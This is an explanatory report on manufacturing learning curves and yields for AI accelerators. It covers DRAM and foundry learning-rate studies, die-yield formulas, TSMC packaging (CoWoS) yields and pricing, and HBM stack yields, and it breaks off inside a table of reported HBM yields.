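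Other companies' output still matters a great deal because there is so much of it. Suppose a company has made 1 million chips and the rest of the world has made 9 million. If each chip made elsewhere counts as 0.3 of one of its own, the company has the equivalent of 3.7 million chips of experience, nearly three-quarters of it from others. If it makes another million while the others make none, its cost falls by only about 7%. If the whole industry doubles its cumulative volume, the company's cost falls by 20%. A chip maker that loses orders can therefore keep learning from an expanding industry, but not if the entire industry cuts production at once.

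The results varied between generations. In the table, the last column comes from a separate estimate and gives the value of one chip of the previous generation, relative to one of the current generation:

| DRAM generation | Learning rate | Learning rate, allowing for time | Value of previous generation's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kilobit | 21.5% | 22.0% | not estimated |
| 16 kilobit | 28.7% | 20.1% | 0.36 |
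| 16 kilobit, 5-volt | 14.0% | 18.5% | about 0 |
| 64 kilobit | 22.9% | 22.1% | 0.31 (not significant) |
| 256 kilobit | 19.6% | 21.3% | 0 |
| 1 megabit | 18.4% | 1.3% | 0.13 |
| 4 megabit | 18.7% | 31.5% | 0 |
| 16 megabit | 16.0% | 6.7% | 0 |

Adding a time trend to the regression lowers the average learning rate only from 20% to 18%, but it greatly changes the estimates for the three newest generations. The estimated rate falls almost to zero for the 1-megabit chip and jumps to 31.5% for the 4-megabit chip. The 4-megabit estimate is that high only because the regression also implies that costs rose steeply over time for other reasons, which is hard to believe. Separating the effect of volume from that of time therefore remains difficult, even with quarterly data on individual companies. The average of about 20% is much better supported than the rate for any one generation.

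### Carry-over between generations

The last column of the table matters most for accelerators because their makers replace them every year or two. Irwin and Klenow found economically meaningful carry-over of learning from one generation to the next in only two of seven cases, from 4- to 16-kilobit chips and from 256-kilobit to 1-megabit chips. The estimate for 64-kilobit chips was large but too imprecise to rule out zero. Consistent with this pattern, seven companies successfully entered the DRAM market around the time of the 64-kilobit generation without having made earlier generations, while five established producers left.

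A hypothetical product shows what is at stake. Suppose a manufacturer makes a million units of each generation at a learning rate of 20%, and trial production gives it the equivalent of 1,000 units of experience before sales begin. If the first unit sold has a cost of 100, the last one costs about 11. The cost of the next generation then depends on how much experience carries over:

| Value of previous generation's output | Cost at launch of next generation | Cost after a million units |
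|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 11 |
| 0.13 | 21 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 9 |

Even a little experience carried over from an earlier product makes the first units of a new one far cheaper to produce, but it has little effect on unit cost by the end of a long production run. This experience matters more in shorter runs, because the manufacturer replaces the product before making enough of it to bring the cost down.

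If no experience carries over from one generation to the next, experience cannot explain why later generations end up cheaper. Each product would start at the top of the same learning curve, and any lasting decline in cost would have to come from research, design or equipment. In a halt, manufacturers would then lose the remaining savings on products already in production, but the lost volume would not affect any longer-term decline. If most experience carries over, lower volume would make every later generation more expensive than it would otherwise have been.

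DRAM is an imperfect guide to how much manufacturing experience carries over from one accelerator to the next. DRAM generations had product cycles of three to five years and usually required changes to the manufacturing process. A new accelerator may use the same process as the one it replaces, in which case more experience should carry over. It is also unclear how much experience carries over to a new generation of HBM.

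Carry-over also changes the estimated learning rate. Irwin and Klenow's estimates imply that including it raises the rate from 29 to 44% for the 16-kilobit chip and from 18 to 35% for the 1-megabit chip. The rate rises because a company that starts with experience from an earlier product goes through fewer doublings while making the new one, so each doubling accounts for more of the same fall in cost. Applying the 44% rate to the output of the new chip alone would predict a far steeper decline than the data show.

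### Learning in foundries

Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, studied chips more similar to the logic dies in accelerators. They used a survey of companies that design chips and have foundries such as TSMC manufacture them. The data from 2004 to 2019 cover about a fifth of the wafers such companies ordered worldwide and exclude memory. The survey records only each foundry's country, so the researchers treated each country as a single supplier. This is a fair approximation for Taiwan, which made 56% of the wafers, because TSMC dominates there.

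They too inferred cost from price, with adjustments for market share, the complexity of the chip, local wages and lasting differences between countries and between technologies. A technology here means a particular combination of wafer size and line width, the size of the smallest features on the chip. Their estimate of a foundry's experience with one technology was roughly:

experience = own output + 0.18 × own output in other technologies + 0.14 × other countries' output in the same technology

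All quantities are cumulative. A wafer that the foundry made itself counted about seven times as much as one that a foreign competitor made with the same technology. With this definition, the learning rate was 22% (95% confidence interval: 16 to 28%). Different assumptions about how foundries compete barely changed this estimate.

The estimated learning rate depended heavily on which output counted as experience. It was 4.5% assuming that a foundry learned only from its own output in each technology, 12.4% if it also learned from its other technologies, and 22.3% if foreign output was included as well.

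Late entrants explain much of this difference. Foundries in Taiwan and Japan started making 90-nanometre chips at high prices, which then fell quickly. China entered later at a much lower price, which fell slowly. If Chinese foundries learned only from their own production, the slow decline suggests that they learned little. If they benefited from what foundries in Taiwan and Japan had learned, their low starting price is a result of that learning.

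The study's case for international spillovers therefore depends on what caused the low entry prices. The model accounts for lasting cost differences between countries, so a permanent subsidy would not distort the result, but a temporary subsidy at launch would look like a spillover. Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule out a temporary subsidy in China. They show that latecomers in other countries also entered at lower prices than Taiwan and Japan had, which makes an explanation specific to China unlikely.

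Better equipment is harder to rule out as an explanation. A foundry that enters several years late can buy machines that suppliers have since improved. Goldberg and colleagues count this as part of the spillover, but accept that it may be learning in a general sense rather than learning by doing. Their model controls for cost changes that affect all technologies in the same quarter, but not for a technology getting cheaper simply because it is older. Cumulative world output also rises as a technology ages, so the estimated effect of volume may include some of that decline.

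The study's 22% is also less comparable to Irwin and Klenow's 20% than it appears, because it is based on prices per wafer, not per working chip. In one contract mentioned by Goldberg and colleagues, TSMC guaranteed a minimum yield of 65% on the first 300 wafers, and the customer bore the risk above that level. If yield rose from 65% to 85% at a constant wafer price, the customer would pay 24% less per working chip, but the survey price would not change. The foundry estimate therefore probably misses much of the benefit of better yields, which were the main form of learning in DRAM.

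Foundries also appear to accept lower profits now to gain experience. Goldberg and colleagues calculate that if suppliers had ignored the effect of current output on future costs, the typical price would have been 9% higher in Taiwan and 2% higher in Japan. A foundry that expected a long halt would have less reason to accept lower profits, and its prices could rise before its costs did.

### Why the studies differ on carry-over

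Goldberg and colleagues describe substantial learning across technologies, while Irwin and Klenow call carry-over weak, but their estimates are closer than these descriptions suggest. Irwin and Klenow's seven DRAM estimates average about 0.11, which is within the margin of error of Goldberg and colleagues' foundry estimate of 0.18 (roughly 0.06 to 0.30). Irwin and Klenow estimated each generation separately and found a few substantial values among several zeros. Goldberg and colleagues estimated one value for all technologies, so their data could contain the same mixture.

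The two studies also differed in which other production they counted as a source of learning. Irwin and Klenow counted only the immediately preceding generation, while Goldberg and colleagues included everything else the foundry had made, older or newer. A foundry that serves many customers keeps several technologies in production at once, which gives its engineers more chances to apply lessons from one to another.

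Siebert (2010), in *Learning-by-Doing and Cannibalization Effects at Multi-Vintage Firms*, used Dataquest figures on DRAM up to 1996 and concentrated on the 256-kilobit chip. Siebert found that doubling a company's output of 64-kilobit chips lowered the cost of its 256-kilobit chips by 12.7%, while Irwin and Klenow had found no carry-over between these two generations. The two studies covered the same product and their periods largely overlapped, so most of the disagreement must come from method.

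One difference is that Irwin and Klenow added the output of both generations together, with a lower weight on the older one, while Siebert gave each generation its own learning curve. Siebert's result is also statistically weak, significant only at the 10% level. Irwin and Klenow found a clear benefit from rivals' production of the same generation. Siebert found no such benefit, but did find one from rivals' production of the previous generation.

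The findings are more consistent for older products. Siebert found that experience was worthless after one generation. Cabral and Leiblein (2001), in *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing*, found a similar limit when they studied which companies adopted a new manufacturing process. Companies with production experience in the preceding generation were more likely to adopt, but experience with older generations made no detectable difference. Some carry-over between neighbouring generations is therefore plausible, though its size is uncertain. Testing whether foundries retain more experience than memory makers would require applying a single method to both.

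Siebert's main finding is that the estimated learning rate rises from 11.7 to 20.9% when the model accounts for companies selling two generations of chips at once. When such a company makes more 256-kilobit chips, it also lowers the price of its 64-kilobit chips, which gives it a reason to limit output. If it still produces a lot, the model implies that it expects to gain a lot from learning. Siebert's earlier working paper, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, had reported the opposite, that accounting for several products lowered measured learning. Both versions used quarterly company data on DRAM. An economist's assumptions about how companies set their output can evidently change the estimate by as much as the effect being measured, so the similarity of the headline rates, all close to 20%, is weak evidence that they are accurate.

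### The work behind rising yields

None of these price studies measured what happened inside a factory. Irwin and Klenow report that as much as 90% of output may be defective early in a chip's life, and that the failure rate can later drop below 10%. That improvement cuts the cost of a working chip by almost 90%, about as much as ten doublings of cumulative output at a learning rate of 20%. After that, perfect yields would save at most another 10%, so yield alone cannot keep one product on an experience curve indefinitely.

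Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that these gains came from deliberate work to raise yields and cut costs rather than automatically from higher volume. IBM engineers had described such work in 1982. Staff at the company's plants in Sindelfingen, Germany, and Burlington, Vermont, regularly compared the causes of failures in the 64-kilobit memory chip, and yields rose at both plants.

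Volume still helps, because each batch gives engineers more failures to study. But a factory that made the same number of wafers with half the engineers would probably learn more slowly, and the cause would not be visible in a learning rate estimated from output alone.

Companies also lose some knowledge when they move a new process from development into full production, because part of what engineers learn applies only to the facility where they developed the process. Hatch and Mowery found that companies introduced new technologies more successfully when they had dedicated development facilities, located them near the factory and installed the same equipment in both.

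Introducing a new process also slows improvement on older lines, because companies move scarce engineers to fix problems on the new one. Frequent product launches may therefore keep manufacturers from getting the full benefit of experience with any one product. If a halt reduced the number of new processes but companies kept their engineers, yields on existing chips could improve faster for a time. An experience curve based only on volume would not predict this.

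### Cost per transistor across the industry

The learning curve is much longer and smoother when the unit is a transistor instead of a chip. In an article on the industry website SemiWiki, Walden Rhines, a former chief executive of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, plots the industry's revenue per transistor from 1954 to 2019 against the number of transistors ever made. With both axes logarithmic, the plot is nearly a straight line. In 2019 revenue per transistor was falling by about 32% a year.

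This analysis uses revenue as a proxy for cost, which has familiar problems. Points for 2017 and 2018 lie above the line because a memory shortage had raised prices. Rhines treats such departures as temporary and expects later prices to fall below the line to compensate. He also separates memory from other chips because memory accounts for far more transistors and has reached a much lower cost per transistor.

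Rhines acknowledges that the curve does not specify how costs fall. This seriously limits its use for predicting the effect of lower output, because shrinking transistors fits more of them on each wafer, which both lowers the cost per transistor and increases the cumulative total produced from the same number of wafers.

Suppose the world's factories make the same number of wafers every year at a constant cost per wafer, while miniaturisation doubles the number of transistors on each wafer every two years. Cost per transistor then halves every two years, and the cumulative number of transistors soon doubles every two years as well. The measured learning rate is 50%, although neither the cost per wafer nor annual wafer output has changed. If wafer output also doubled every two years, the cumulative number of transistors would quadruple in that time and the measured learning rate would be only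 29%, even though cost per transistor would still halve every two years.

In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalls a period in the 1970s when the total number of transistors ever made more than doubled each year. But according to Semiconductor Digest, the cost of a square centimetre of finished silicon stayed about the same, or rose only slowly, from the start of the industry to 2003. Nearly all of the long decline in cost per transistor therefore came from fitting more transistors into each square centimetre.

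Learning still helped keep the cost of silicon flat while the process became more difficult. Typical yields rose from 20–40% for leading products in the 1970s to 80–90% in the 1990s. Larger wafers and faster machines also helped. A lithography machine, which prints the circuit pattern, cost $500,000 in 1980 and handled up to 40 four-inch wafers an hour. By 2003 one could cost over $10 million, but it handled 90 wafers an hour, each 300 millimetres across. In both years, a manufacturer paid roughly $155 for each square centimetre of hourly capacity.

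Raising yields from 30 to 85% cuts the cost of a working chip by less than two-thirds, but shrinking line widths from 20 to 3 micrometres fits about 44 times as many transistors in the same area. The Office of Technology Assessment reported about that much shrinkage between the early 1970s and 1983.

The Semiconductor Digest article proposes a curve that avoids part of this problem. It plots the smallest feature size against the total area of silicon the industry has produced, which does not grow merely because transistors shrink. The points again fall roughly on a straight line, apart from a slowdown in the early 1990s. The article's explanation is that smaller transistors open new markets, and companies reinvest part of the extra sales in further miniaturisation. This is the argument that sales matter because they pay for research, applied to the whole industry.

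## Yield gains in processor dies and advanced packaging

Once a chip is in production, higher volume lowers its unit cost mainly by raising yield, which depends on how many flaws the process leaves on each wafer.

### From defect density to the cost of a die

Defect density, D, is the average number of fatal flaws per square centimetre of processed silicon. If flaws land at random and independently of each other, the share of dies that have none is:

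Y = e^(-A × D)

The Poisson yield formula is Y = e^(-A × D), where Y is the yield, A is the area of the die in square centimetres, and D is the average number of flaws per square centimetre. It can be derived by dividing the die into a very large number n of tiny squares. Each has a probability of A × D / n of containing a flaw, so the chance that all of them are clean is (1 - A × D / n)^n, which approaches e^(-A × D) as n grows.

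The logic die in Nvidia's H100 has an area of about 8.14 square centimetres. At a defect density of 0.10 per square centimetre, the average die has 0.81 defects, and 44% of dies have none. If the foundry halves the defect density to 0.05, yield rises to 67%. On a $17,500 wafer with room for 60 of these dies, the cost of a good die falls by a third, from $658 to $438.

The same improvement saves much less on a small die. The yield of a one-square-centimetre phone processor would rise from 90% to 95%, cutting its cost by only 5%. A die twice the size of the H100's would yield just 20% at a defect density of 0.10 and cost almost $3,000, while two separate H100-sized dies would cost about $1,300 together. Nvidia could not make the double-size die anyway, because it exceeds the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. But the cost difference is another reason to join several dies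 in one package.

Real flaws tend to cluster, so the formula underestimates yield, because several flaws on the same die spoil only that die. A common correction is Y = (1 + A × D / α)^(-α), where a smaller α means stronger clustering. With an α of 2, the two yields for the H100-sized die become 51% and 69%, and the saving from halving the defect density shrinks from 33% to 27%.

### Selling dies with faulty blocks

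Most of an accelerator's logic die consists of copies of the same processing block. If one block is flawed, the manufacturer can permanently switch it off and still sell the die. The H100's die has 144 such blocks, and the most powerful version uses 132 of them, leaving 12 spare. Nvidia can sell dies with more faulty blocks as a cheaper model.

Flaws in circuits that all the blocks share are still fatal. Suppose that blocks Nvidia can switch off take up 60% of the die, and the other 40% has no spares. At realistic defect densities, more than 12 faulty blocks on one die are extremely unlikely, so only flaws in the 40% matter, and the usable yield is e^(-0.4 × A × D). The table applies both formulas to the same $17,500 wafer:

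| Flaws per cm² | Yield without rescue | Cost per good die | Yield with rescue | Cost per usable die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4% | $7,568 | 27% | $1,073 |
| 0.20 | 20% | $1,486 | 52% | $559 |
| 0.10 | 44% | $658 | 72% | $404 |
| 0.05 | 67% | $438 | 85% | $343 |
| 0.025 | 82% | $357 | 92% | $316 |
| 0 | 100% | $292 | 100% | $292 |

At a defect density of 0.10, rescuing flawed dies lowers the cost of a die by 39%, more than the 33% the foundry would save by halving the density to 0.05 without rescue. With rescue, the same halving saves only 15%.

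Rescuing flawed dies also reduces performance somewhat. Nvidia wants all H100s of the same model to perform alike, so it switches off 12 working blocks even on a flawless die, losing 8% of the die's processing capacity. If defects later become rare enough, a designer can leave more blocks on in the next version. Learning then makes the chip faster but may not lower its unit cost at all.

Die cost would not follow an experience curve even if defect density followed one exactly. Suppose each doubling of cumulative wafers lowers defect density by 20%, and defective dies cannot be salvaged. The next doubling then cuts the cost of an H100-sized die by 28% at a density of 0.20 defects per cm², by 15% at 0.10 and by 8% at 0.05. A learning rate measured in the first months of production would therefore greatly overstate later savings.

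### How a factory removes defects

Engineers first locate the flaws. Inspection machines scan some of the wafers between processing steps, and electrical tests at the end show which dies failed. The pattern of failures often suggests a cause. A fault in the same place on every die points to the mask (the stencil for one layer of the circuit) or to the design, while a ring of failures near the wafer's edge suggests that a machine treated the surface unevenly. Engineers then cut open failed dies, examine them under an electron microscope and check which machines processed the wafers they came from. Once they have a likely cause, they test a fix by running wafers with and without it.

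Volume matters most in the final comparison, when engineers test whether a change has raised yield. If the change raises yield from 60 to 70%, they need about 180 dies made with it and 180 made without it, or three wafers of each, for the difference to exceed two standard errors. To detect an improvement from 60 to 62%, they need almost 4,800 dies of each, or about 80 wafers. In practice they need even more, because wafers also differ for unrelated reasons. Engineers usually find the big problems early, and the smaller, rarer ones that remain each take more wafers to find and fix. This plausibly explains why costs fall by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of volume rather than with each additional thousand wafers.

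Other parts of the work depend more on engineering time. Engineers have to interpret the failures and design a fix, and a wafer then takes roughly three months to pass through an advanced factory. A foundry with ten times as many wafers can run more experiments at once, but each one still takes as long. This part of learning would look like an effect of time in the regressions described earlier.

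New tools can also raise yield. Each processing step can introduce defects, so a machine that replaces several steps with one tends to reduce them. TSMC's 5-nanometre process, N5, made more use of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints finer patterns than the older deep ultraviolet machines. Cutress (2020), in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, suggests that this partly explains N5's low defect density, because one EUV step can replace four older ones. TSMC's N6, a revision of its 7-nanometre process, N7, offers a cleaner comparison. According to TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI*, a customer can move an existing N7 design to N6 without changing the die size and get a better yield, because N6 uses fewer masks and a simpler process.

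According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*, TSMC said at a 2025 symposium that production volume and product variety were the main drivers of falling defect density. Variety helps because some flaws appear only in certain patterns, and different designs contain different patterns. As the largest foundry, TSMC has an interest in persuading customers that volume brings quality, but the statistics of small improvements support its argument.

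### Defect density in recent TSMC processes

TSMC occasionally publishes defect densities at industry events. By late 2019, three quarters after high-volume production began, its 7-nanometre process, N7, had reached 0.09 defects per square centimetre. In August 2020, N5 was in its first months of high-volume production and had a density of 0.10 to 0.11, which TSMC expected to fall below 0.10 in the following quarter. Cutress considers anything below 0.5 good, but at 0.5 a die the size of the H100's would have a yield below 2%. At TSMC's published densities, the yield for a die that size would be 48% on N7 and 41 to 44% on N5 if no defective dies were rescued. Epoch AI's estimate that 50 to 85% of accelerator dies pass testing is easier to explain if manufacturers rescue many defective ones.

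N5 also had fewer defects than N7 had at the same point in its development, although its transistors are smaller. Two quarters before mass production, the 2-nanometre process, N2, had a lower defect density than N3, N5 and N7 had at the same stage, even though it was TSMC's first process with a new type of transistor. According to Tom's Hardware, N5 had the steepest early decline in defect density, and N7 improved more gradually.

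Each process's own production volume does not easily explain these comparisons. Before mass production, N2 had been used for little besides trial wafers and early customer designs, so its low defect density must have come mainly from development work, better equipment and experience with earlier processes. TSMC did say that customers had submitted more designs for N2 than for its predecessors at that stage, which gave engineers more variety to learn from.

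TSMC plots defect density against quarters before and after the start of mass production, not against wafers made. Output rises steeply in those quarters, so the curves cannot separate the effect of volume from that of time. Epoch AI's estimates imply that TSMC made about 2 million 3-nanometre wafers in 2024 and 2025, including 400,000 in the final quarter. At the final quarter's rate, another 2 million would take five quarters. If defect density were already 0.05 per square centimetre and fell by 20% over that time, an H100-sized die would become 8% cheaper with all defective dies discarded, or 3% cheaper with some rescued.

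### Packaging, from Xilinx to Blackwell

In packaging, the largest improvements came from solving specific engineering problems. TSMC developed CoWoS with Xilinx, a maker of programmable chips, and at one point none of the packages worked. In *Behind CoWoS (part 1)*, Ho (2026) interviewed Shin-Puu Jeng, a former TSMC packaging executive, about this "0% yield crisis", which involved the thin silicon interposer beneath the dies. An experience curve does not apply at this stage, because the cost per working unit is undefined when no units work.

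According to TSMC's *Off-chip Interconnect*, the company's research on mounting a large programmable chip on a silicon interposer eventually achieved high yield through better control of mechanical stress, a more robust design and changes to the order of manufacturing steps. CoWoS, TSMC's interposer packaging process, went into production in 2012. In October 2013, TSMC (2013) announced that all of Xilinx's 28-nanometre CoWoS products were in volume production.

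The original version, now called CoWoS-S, uses a single piece of silicon as the interposer. The interposer can be up to about 2,700 square millimetres, or 3.3 reticles, according to TSMC's *CoWoS®*. A reticle here is the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, a little over 800 square millimetres. For larger packages, TSMC recommends other versions, including CoWoS-L, which replaces most of the silicon with organic material and embeds small silicon bridges where dies need dense connections. Nvidia's H100 uses CoWoS-S. According to 3D InCites, the B100 and B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, were the industry's first products to use CoWoS-L.

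The new structure caused problems in 2024. Silicon and organic material expand by different amounts when heated, which can warp the package. The bridges between Blackwell's two logic dies also need extremely accurate placement, because they carry 10 terabytes of data per second. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, relayed rumours that the bridges and the top metal layers of the logic die needed a redesign, and cited the redesign as a main cause of a delay of several months.

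Nvidia confirmed only part of this account. Its chief financial officer said the company had made "a change to the Blackwell GPU mask to improve production yield" (The Next Platform, 2024). Chief executive Jensen Huang said the change was complete and had not altered how the chip functioned (CRN, *Nvidia*). Epoch AI concludes that the new mask had resolved the yield problem by late 2024 and that CoWoS-L yields continued to improve through 2025.

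The largest gain in Blackwell's packaging yield therefore appears to have come from a redesign. TSMC and Nvidia needed to build some packages to find the fault, but building many more with the old mask would have mostly produced more scrap. The gradual improvement in 2025 looks more like learning from volume, though no published data separate the effect of volume from that of further engineering changes.

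In May 2026, a TSMC vice president said that yields on an even larger package, the 5.5-reticle version of CoWoS, had exceeded 98% (Chang and Chao, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*, 2026). In August, another vice president, Jun He, said that yields were consistently above 98% for several customers' AI products and as high as 99% for some (TrendForce, *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield*, 2026).

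### What a failed package destroys

Packaging failures also ruin the dies and memory inside, because thousands of microscopic solder connections attach each component and manufacturers generally cannot remove a part intact after bonding and sealing it. One bad joint can therefore ruin every die and memory stack in the package. A B200 package contains two logic dies, each close to the size of a full reticle, and eight stacks of HBM, according to TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025).

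Suppose a package contains $900 of logic dies and $2,500 of memory, and TSMC charges $600 to put them together. The cost of a working package is then $4,000 divided by the packaging yield:

| Packaging yield | Cost per working package | Cost of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| 90% | $4,444 | $444 |
| 95% | $4,211 | $211 |
| 98% | $4,082 | $82 |
| 100% | $4,000 | $0 |

Raising the packaging yield from 90% to 98% saves $362 per working package, or 60% of what TSMC charges for packaging. The saving grows with the value of the components, so the same failure rate costs more as Nvidia puts more memory in each package.

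Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) lists yield risk and high scrap costs among the drawbacks of CoWoS, in an analysis of how Intel might compete with it. This can be consistent with TSMC's figures, because scrap can be costly even at a 98% yield if each failed package contains thousands of dollars' worth of parts. TSMC's percentages are also the company's own and cover selected products, and a new customer's first packages may have lower yields.

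### How little remains to be gained

At a packaging yield of 98%, eliminating every remaining failure would lower the cost of a working package by only 2%. Logic dies have more room for improvement but make up a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI's cost shares for late 2025 put logic at 13% of the parts bill. At that share, perfect logic yields would save about 2% of the bill if yields are now 85%, and 6 or 7% if they are 50%. Adding perfect packaging would bring the total saving to between 4 and 8%. These figures exclude any savings from better memory-stack yields.

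Larger savings would have to come from something other than higher yields on the current product, possibly from a larger package that holds more computing power and memory. TSMC (2026) plans to start producing a 14-reticle version of CoWoS in 2028, with about ten large logic dies and 20 HBM stacks, and to offer larger versions in 2029.

Packages with more components are harder to make. If a B200-like package has ten components and any faulty attachment ruins it, a 98% yield allows about one failure in 500 attachments. At that rate, a package with 30 components would yield only 94%. To reach 98% again, TSMC would have to reduce failures to about one in 1,500 attachments, and each failed package would still destroy about three times as many parts.

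By area alone, a round 300-millimetre wafer has room for at most six 14-reticle packages, and it fits fewer in practice because rectangles leave gaps at the edge. TSMC is developing a process called CoPoS, which uses rectangular panels instead. According to 金融界's *AI需求致封测产能紧张，台积电拟上调CoWoS封装报价最高20%* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, CoPoS is meant to accommodate larger packages and lower their cost. That saving would come from a new process, whose yield may well start lower.

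Intel's competing technology, EMIB-T, is at an earlier stage. Chang and Chao give its reported yield as about 90%. At that yield, the hypothetical $4,000 package would cost 9% more than at TSMC's 98%, even if Intel charged the same for packaging. In September 2026, DIGITIMES reported that Google was considering CoWoS as a backup for an AI chip due in 2027 because EMIB-T substrate yields were lagging.

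However, a new product can start with high yields. TSMC reported yields above 98% for 5.5-reticle packages in the year it began mass-producing them. Engineers must have solved most of the problems during development or on smaller packages. According to TrendForce, TSMC says it has shortened the development cycle for each generation of CoWoS from about two years to one by involving suppliers and customers earlier. It plans to agree on test conditions with them a year before mass production. Much of the yield improvement now seems to happen before a product reaches significant cumulative volume.

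### A price rise despite high yields

In October 2026, with yields above 98%, TSMC was reportedly considering raising the price of CoWoS. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* attributed the possible increase, of up to 20%, to strained capacity and longer equipment delivery times. TSMC had not confirmed the report. 金融界 gave a range of 10 to 20% and reported that demand had spread from GPUs to server processors and custom chips. Equipment delivery times had lengthened from 3–6 months to 6–8 months. The same article quoted TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, as calling the yield of the company's five-reticle packages excellent.

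In the example above, a 20% price increase would add $120 to the $600 TSMC charges per package, while eliminating all remaining failures would save only $82. Based on Epoch AI's cost shares, the reported range of price increases would raise an accelerator's parts bill by 1.5 to 3%, enough to cancel several years of small yield gains for the buyer.

Part of the increase could reflect higher costs, since TSMC has to pay for new factories and equipment, but both reports emphasise scarce capacity. An economist who inferred CoWoS costs from late-2026 prices, as Irwin and Klenow did for DRAM, could easily conclude that TSMC had become worse at packaging, even though its yields were the highest it had reported for packages of that size.

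## Yield and cost in high-bandwidth memory

In HBM, the most expensive part of an accelerator, yield losses multiply because one faulty layer can ruin a whole stack.

### From DRAM wafer to finished stack

*Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes how manufacturers turn DRAM wafers into HBM. The factory etches narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with metal to form through-silicon vias (TSVs), which carry power and data between the layers. It then adds microscopic solder bumps, mounts the wafer on a temporary carrier, grinds the back until the ends of the vias emerge, and adds bumps on that side too. After cutting the wafer, it bonds 8 or 12 DRAM dies on top of a base die, a logic chip that connects the stack to the processor. The top die needs no vias and is left thicker to survive later handling.

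The dies in a high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stack have to be very thin. Up to HBM3E, the generation in most accelerators sold in 2025, a stack could be at most 720 micrometres tall. A stack of 12 memory dies and a base die therefore has about 55 micrometres for each die and the gap beneath it. Dies this thin warp and crack easily. The vias connecting the dies are only about 40 micrometres apart, so the bonding machine has to place each die to within a few micrometres.

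SK Hynix bonds the layers of a stack by melting all the joints at once and filling the gaps with a moulded material, while Samsung and Micron press and heat each layer separately. Patel and colleagues consider the SK Hynix method more productive, and pressing can damage the bumps.

If each bonding step succeeds with probability y, independently of the others, a stack with n steps has a yield of:

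Y = y^n

A 12-layer stack has 12 steps, because the first DRAM die has to bond to the base die.

| Yield per step | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 78% | 69% | 61% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |

Raising the yield per step from 97% to 99% cuts the cost of a working 12-layer stack by 22%. Adding layers offsets some of the savings from earlier yield improvements. At 97% per step, moving from 12 to 16 layers lowers the stack yield from 69% to 61%, and failures alone make each gigabyte 13% more expensive. The formula is also too optimistic for tall stacks because, as Patel and colleagues point out, a slight unevenness that is harmless in one layer can add up over many.

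Flaws in the DRAM dies themselves would be far more damaging if manufacturers stacked dies without testing them. At a die yield of 80%, only 7% of 12-layer stacks would have no bad die. Testing first means that the manufacturer discards a bad die before it can ruin eleven good ones. The cost of a working stack is then roughly:

C = (12 × d / Yd + B + A) / Ys

Suppose a memory stack contains 12 DRAM dies, each costing $8 to make, and 80% of the dies work. The base die costs $50, assembly costs $30 and 70% of finished stacks work. Each working stack then costs $286. Raising the die yield to 90% would save $19 per working stack, while raising the stack yield to 80% instead would save $36, because a failed stack wastes everything in it.

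A looser standard, as well as experience, can help manufacturers avoid these losses. Memory makers had considered hybrid bonding, which saves height by joining dies without bumps, but getting acceptable yields with it is difficult and expensive. JEDEC, which sets memory standards, instead raised the height limit to 775 micrometres, which lets manufacturers build 16-layer stacks with bumps.

### Why a gigabyte of HBM takes three times the silicon

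Micron disclosed in June 2024 that HBM3E needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as DDR5, the current standard for ordinary DRAM, according to Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages*. Much of the difference comes from the vias and the wide connection to the processor, which take up room on every die. Patel and colleagues give a density of 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre for one of SK Hynix's DDR4 chips and 0.16 for its HBM3. By that comparison, HBM3 needs 1.85 times the area per bit before any yield losses.

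Lower yield can account for the rest. Suppose 90% of ordinary DRAM dies work, while HBM loses 20% of its dies at the wafer stage and then 30% of its stacks. Then 56% of the HBM silicon ends up in a product, and the ratio becomes 1.85 × 0.90 / 0.56, or about 3.0. If HBM had the same yield as ordinary DRAM, the ratio would still be 1.85. Manufacturing experience can remove the yield losses, but recovering the area that the wiring takes requires a new design.

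The amount of wafer used per bit of HBM also seems to be rising relative to other DRAM. DRAMeXchange's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) reports TrendForce's estimates that HBM took 18% of DRAM wafers at the three largest makers and supplied 8% of bits at the end of 2025. TrendForce expected those shares to reach 22% and 9% at the end of 2026, then 30% and 13% at the end of 2027. The shares imply that a bit of HBM uses 2.5 times as much wafer as a bit of other DRAM in 2025 and 2.9 times as much in 2026 and 2027. Rounding makes the change uncertain, but Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* reports that Micron described the same trend at a conference in August 2026 and does not expect newer products to ease it. HBM4 has 2,048 data connections per stack, twice as many as HBM3E.

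### Reported yields by generation

Manufacturers rarely publish HBM yields, and most available figures are press estimates. Estimates for Samsung's HBM4 appear in *메모리 반도체 3사, 'HBM4 수율' 경쟁 점화…하반기 수익 판가름* (권, 2026) and *Samsung HBM4 yield nears 80%* (Wang, 2026). *삼성, HBM4E 수율 70% 넘겼다…HBM 초격차 총력전* (정 and 임, 2026) covers HBM4E, the next generation. SK Hynix has compared its HBM4 yield with that of HBM3E without giving a number, according to *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026). Patel and colleagues ranked the makers during the HBM3E years, also without percentages.

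| Date | Maker and product | Reported yield | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | SK Hynix and Micron, HBM | Well below ordinary DRAM | Analysts' assessment |
| August 2025 | Samsung, HBM | Lower still | Analysts' assessment |
| Early 2026 | Samsung, DRAM dies for HBM4 | Above 80% | Press estimate |
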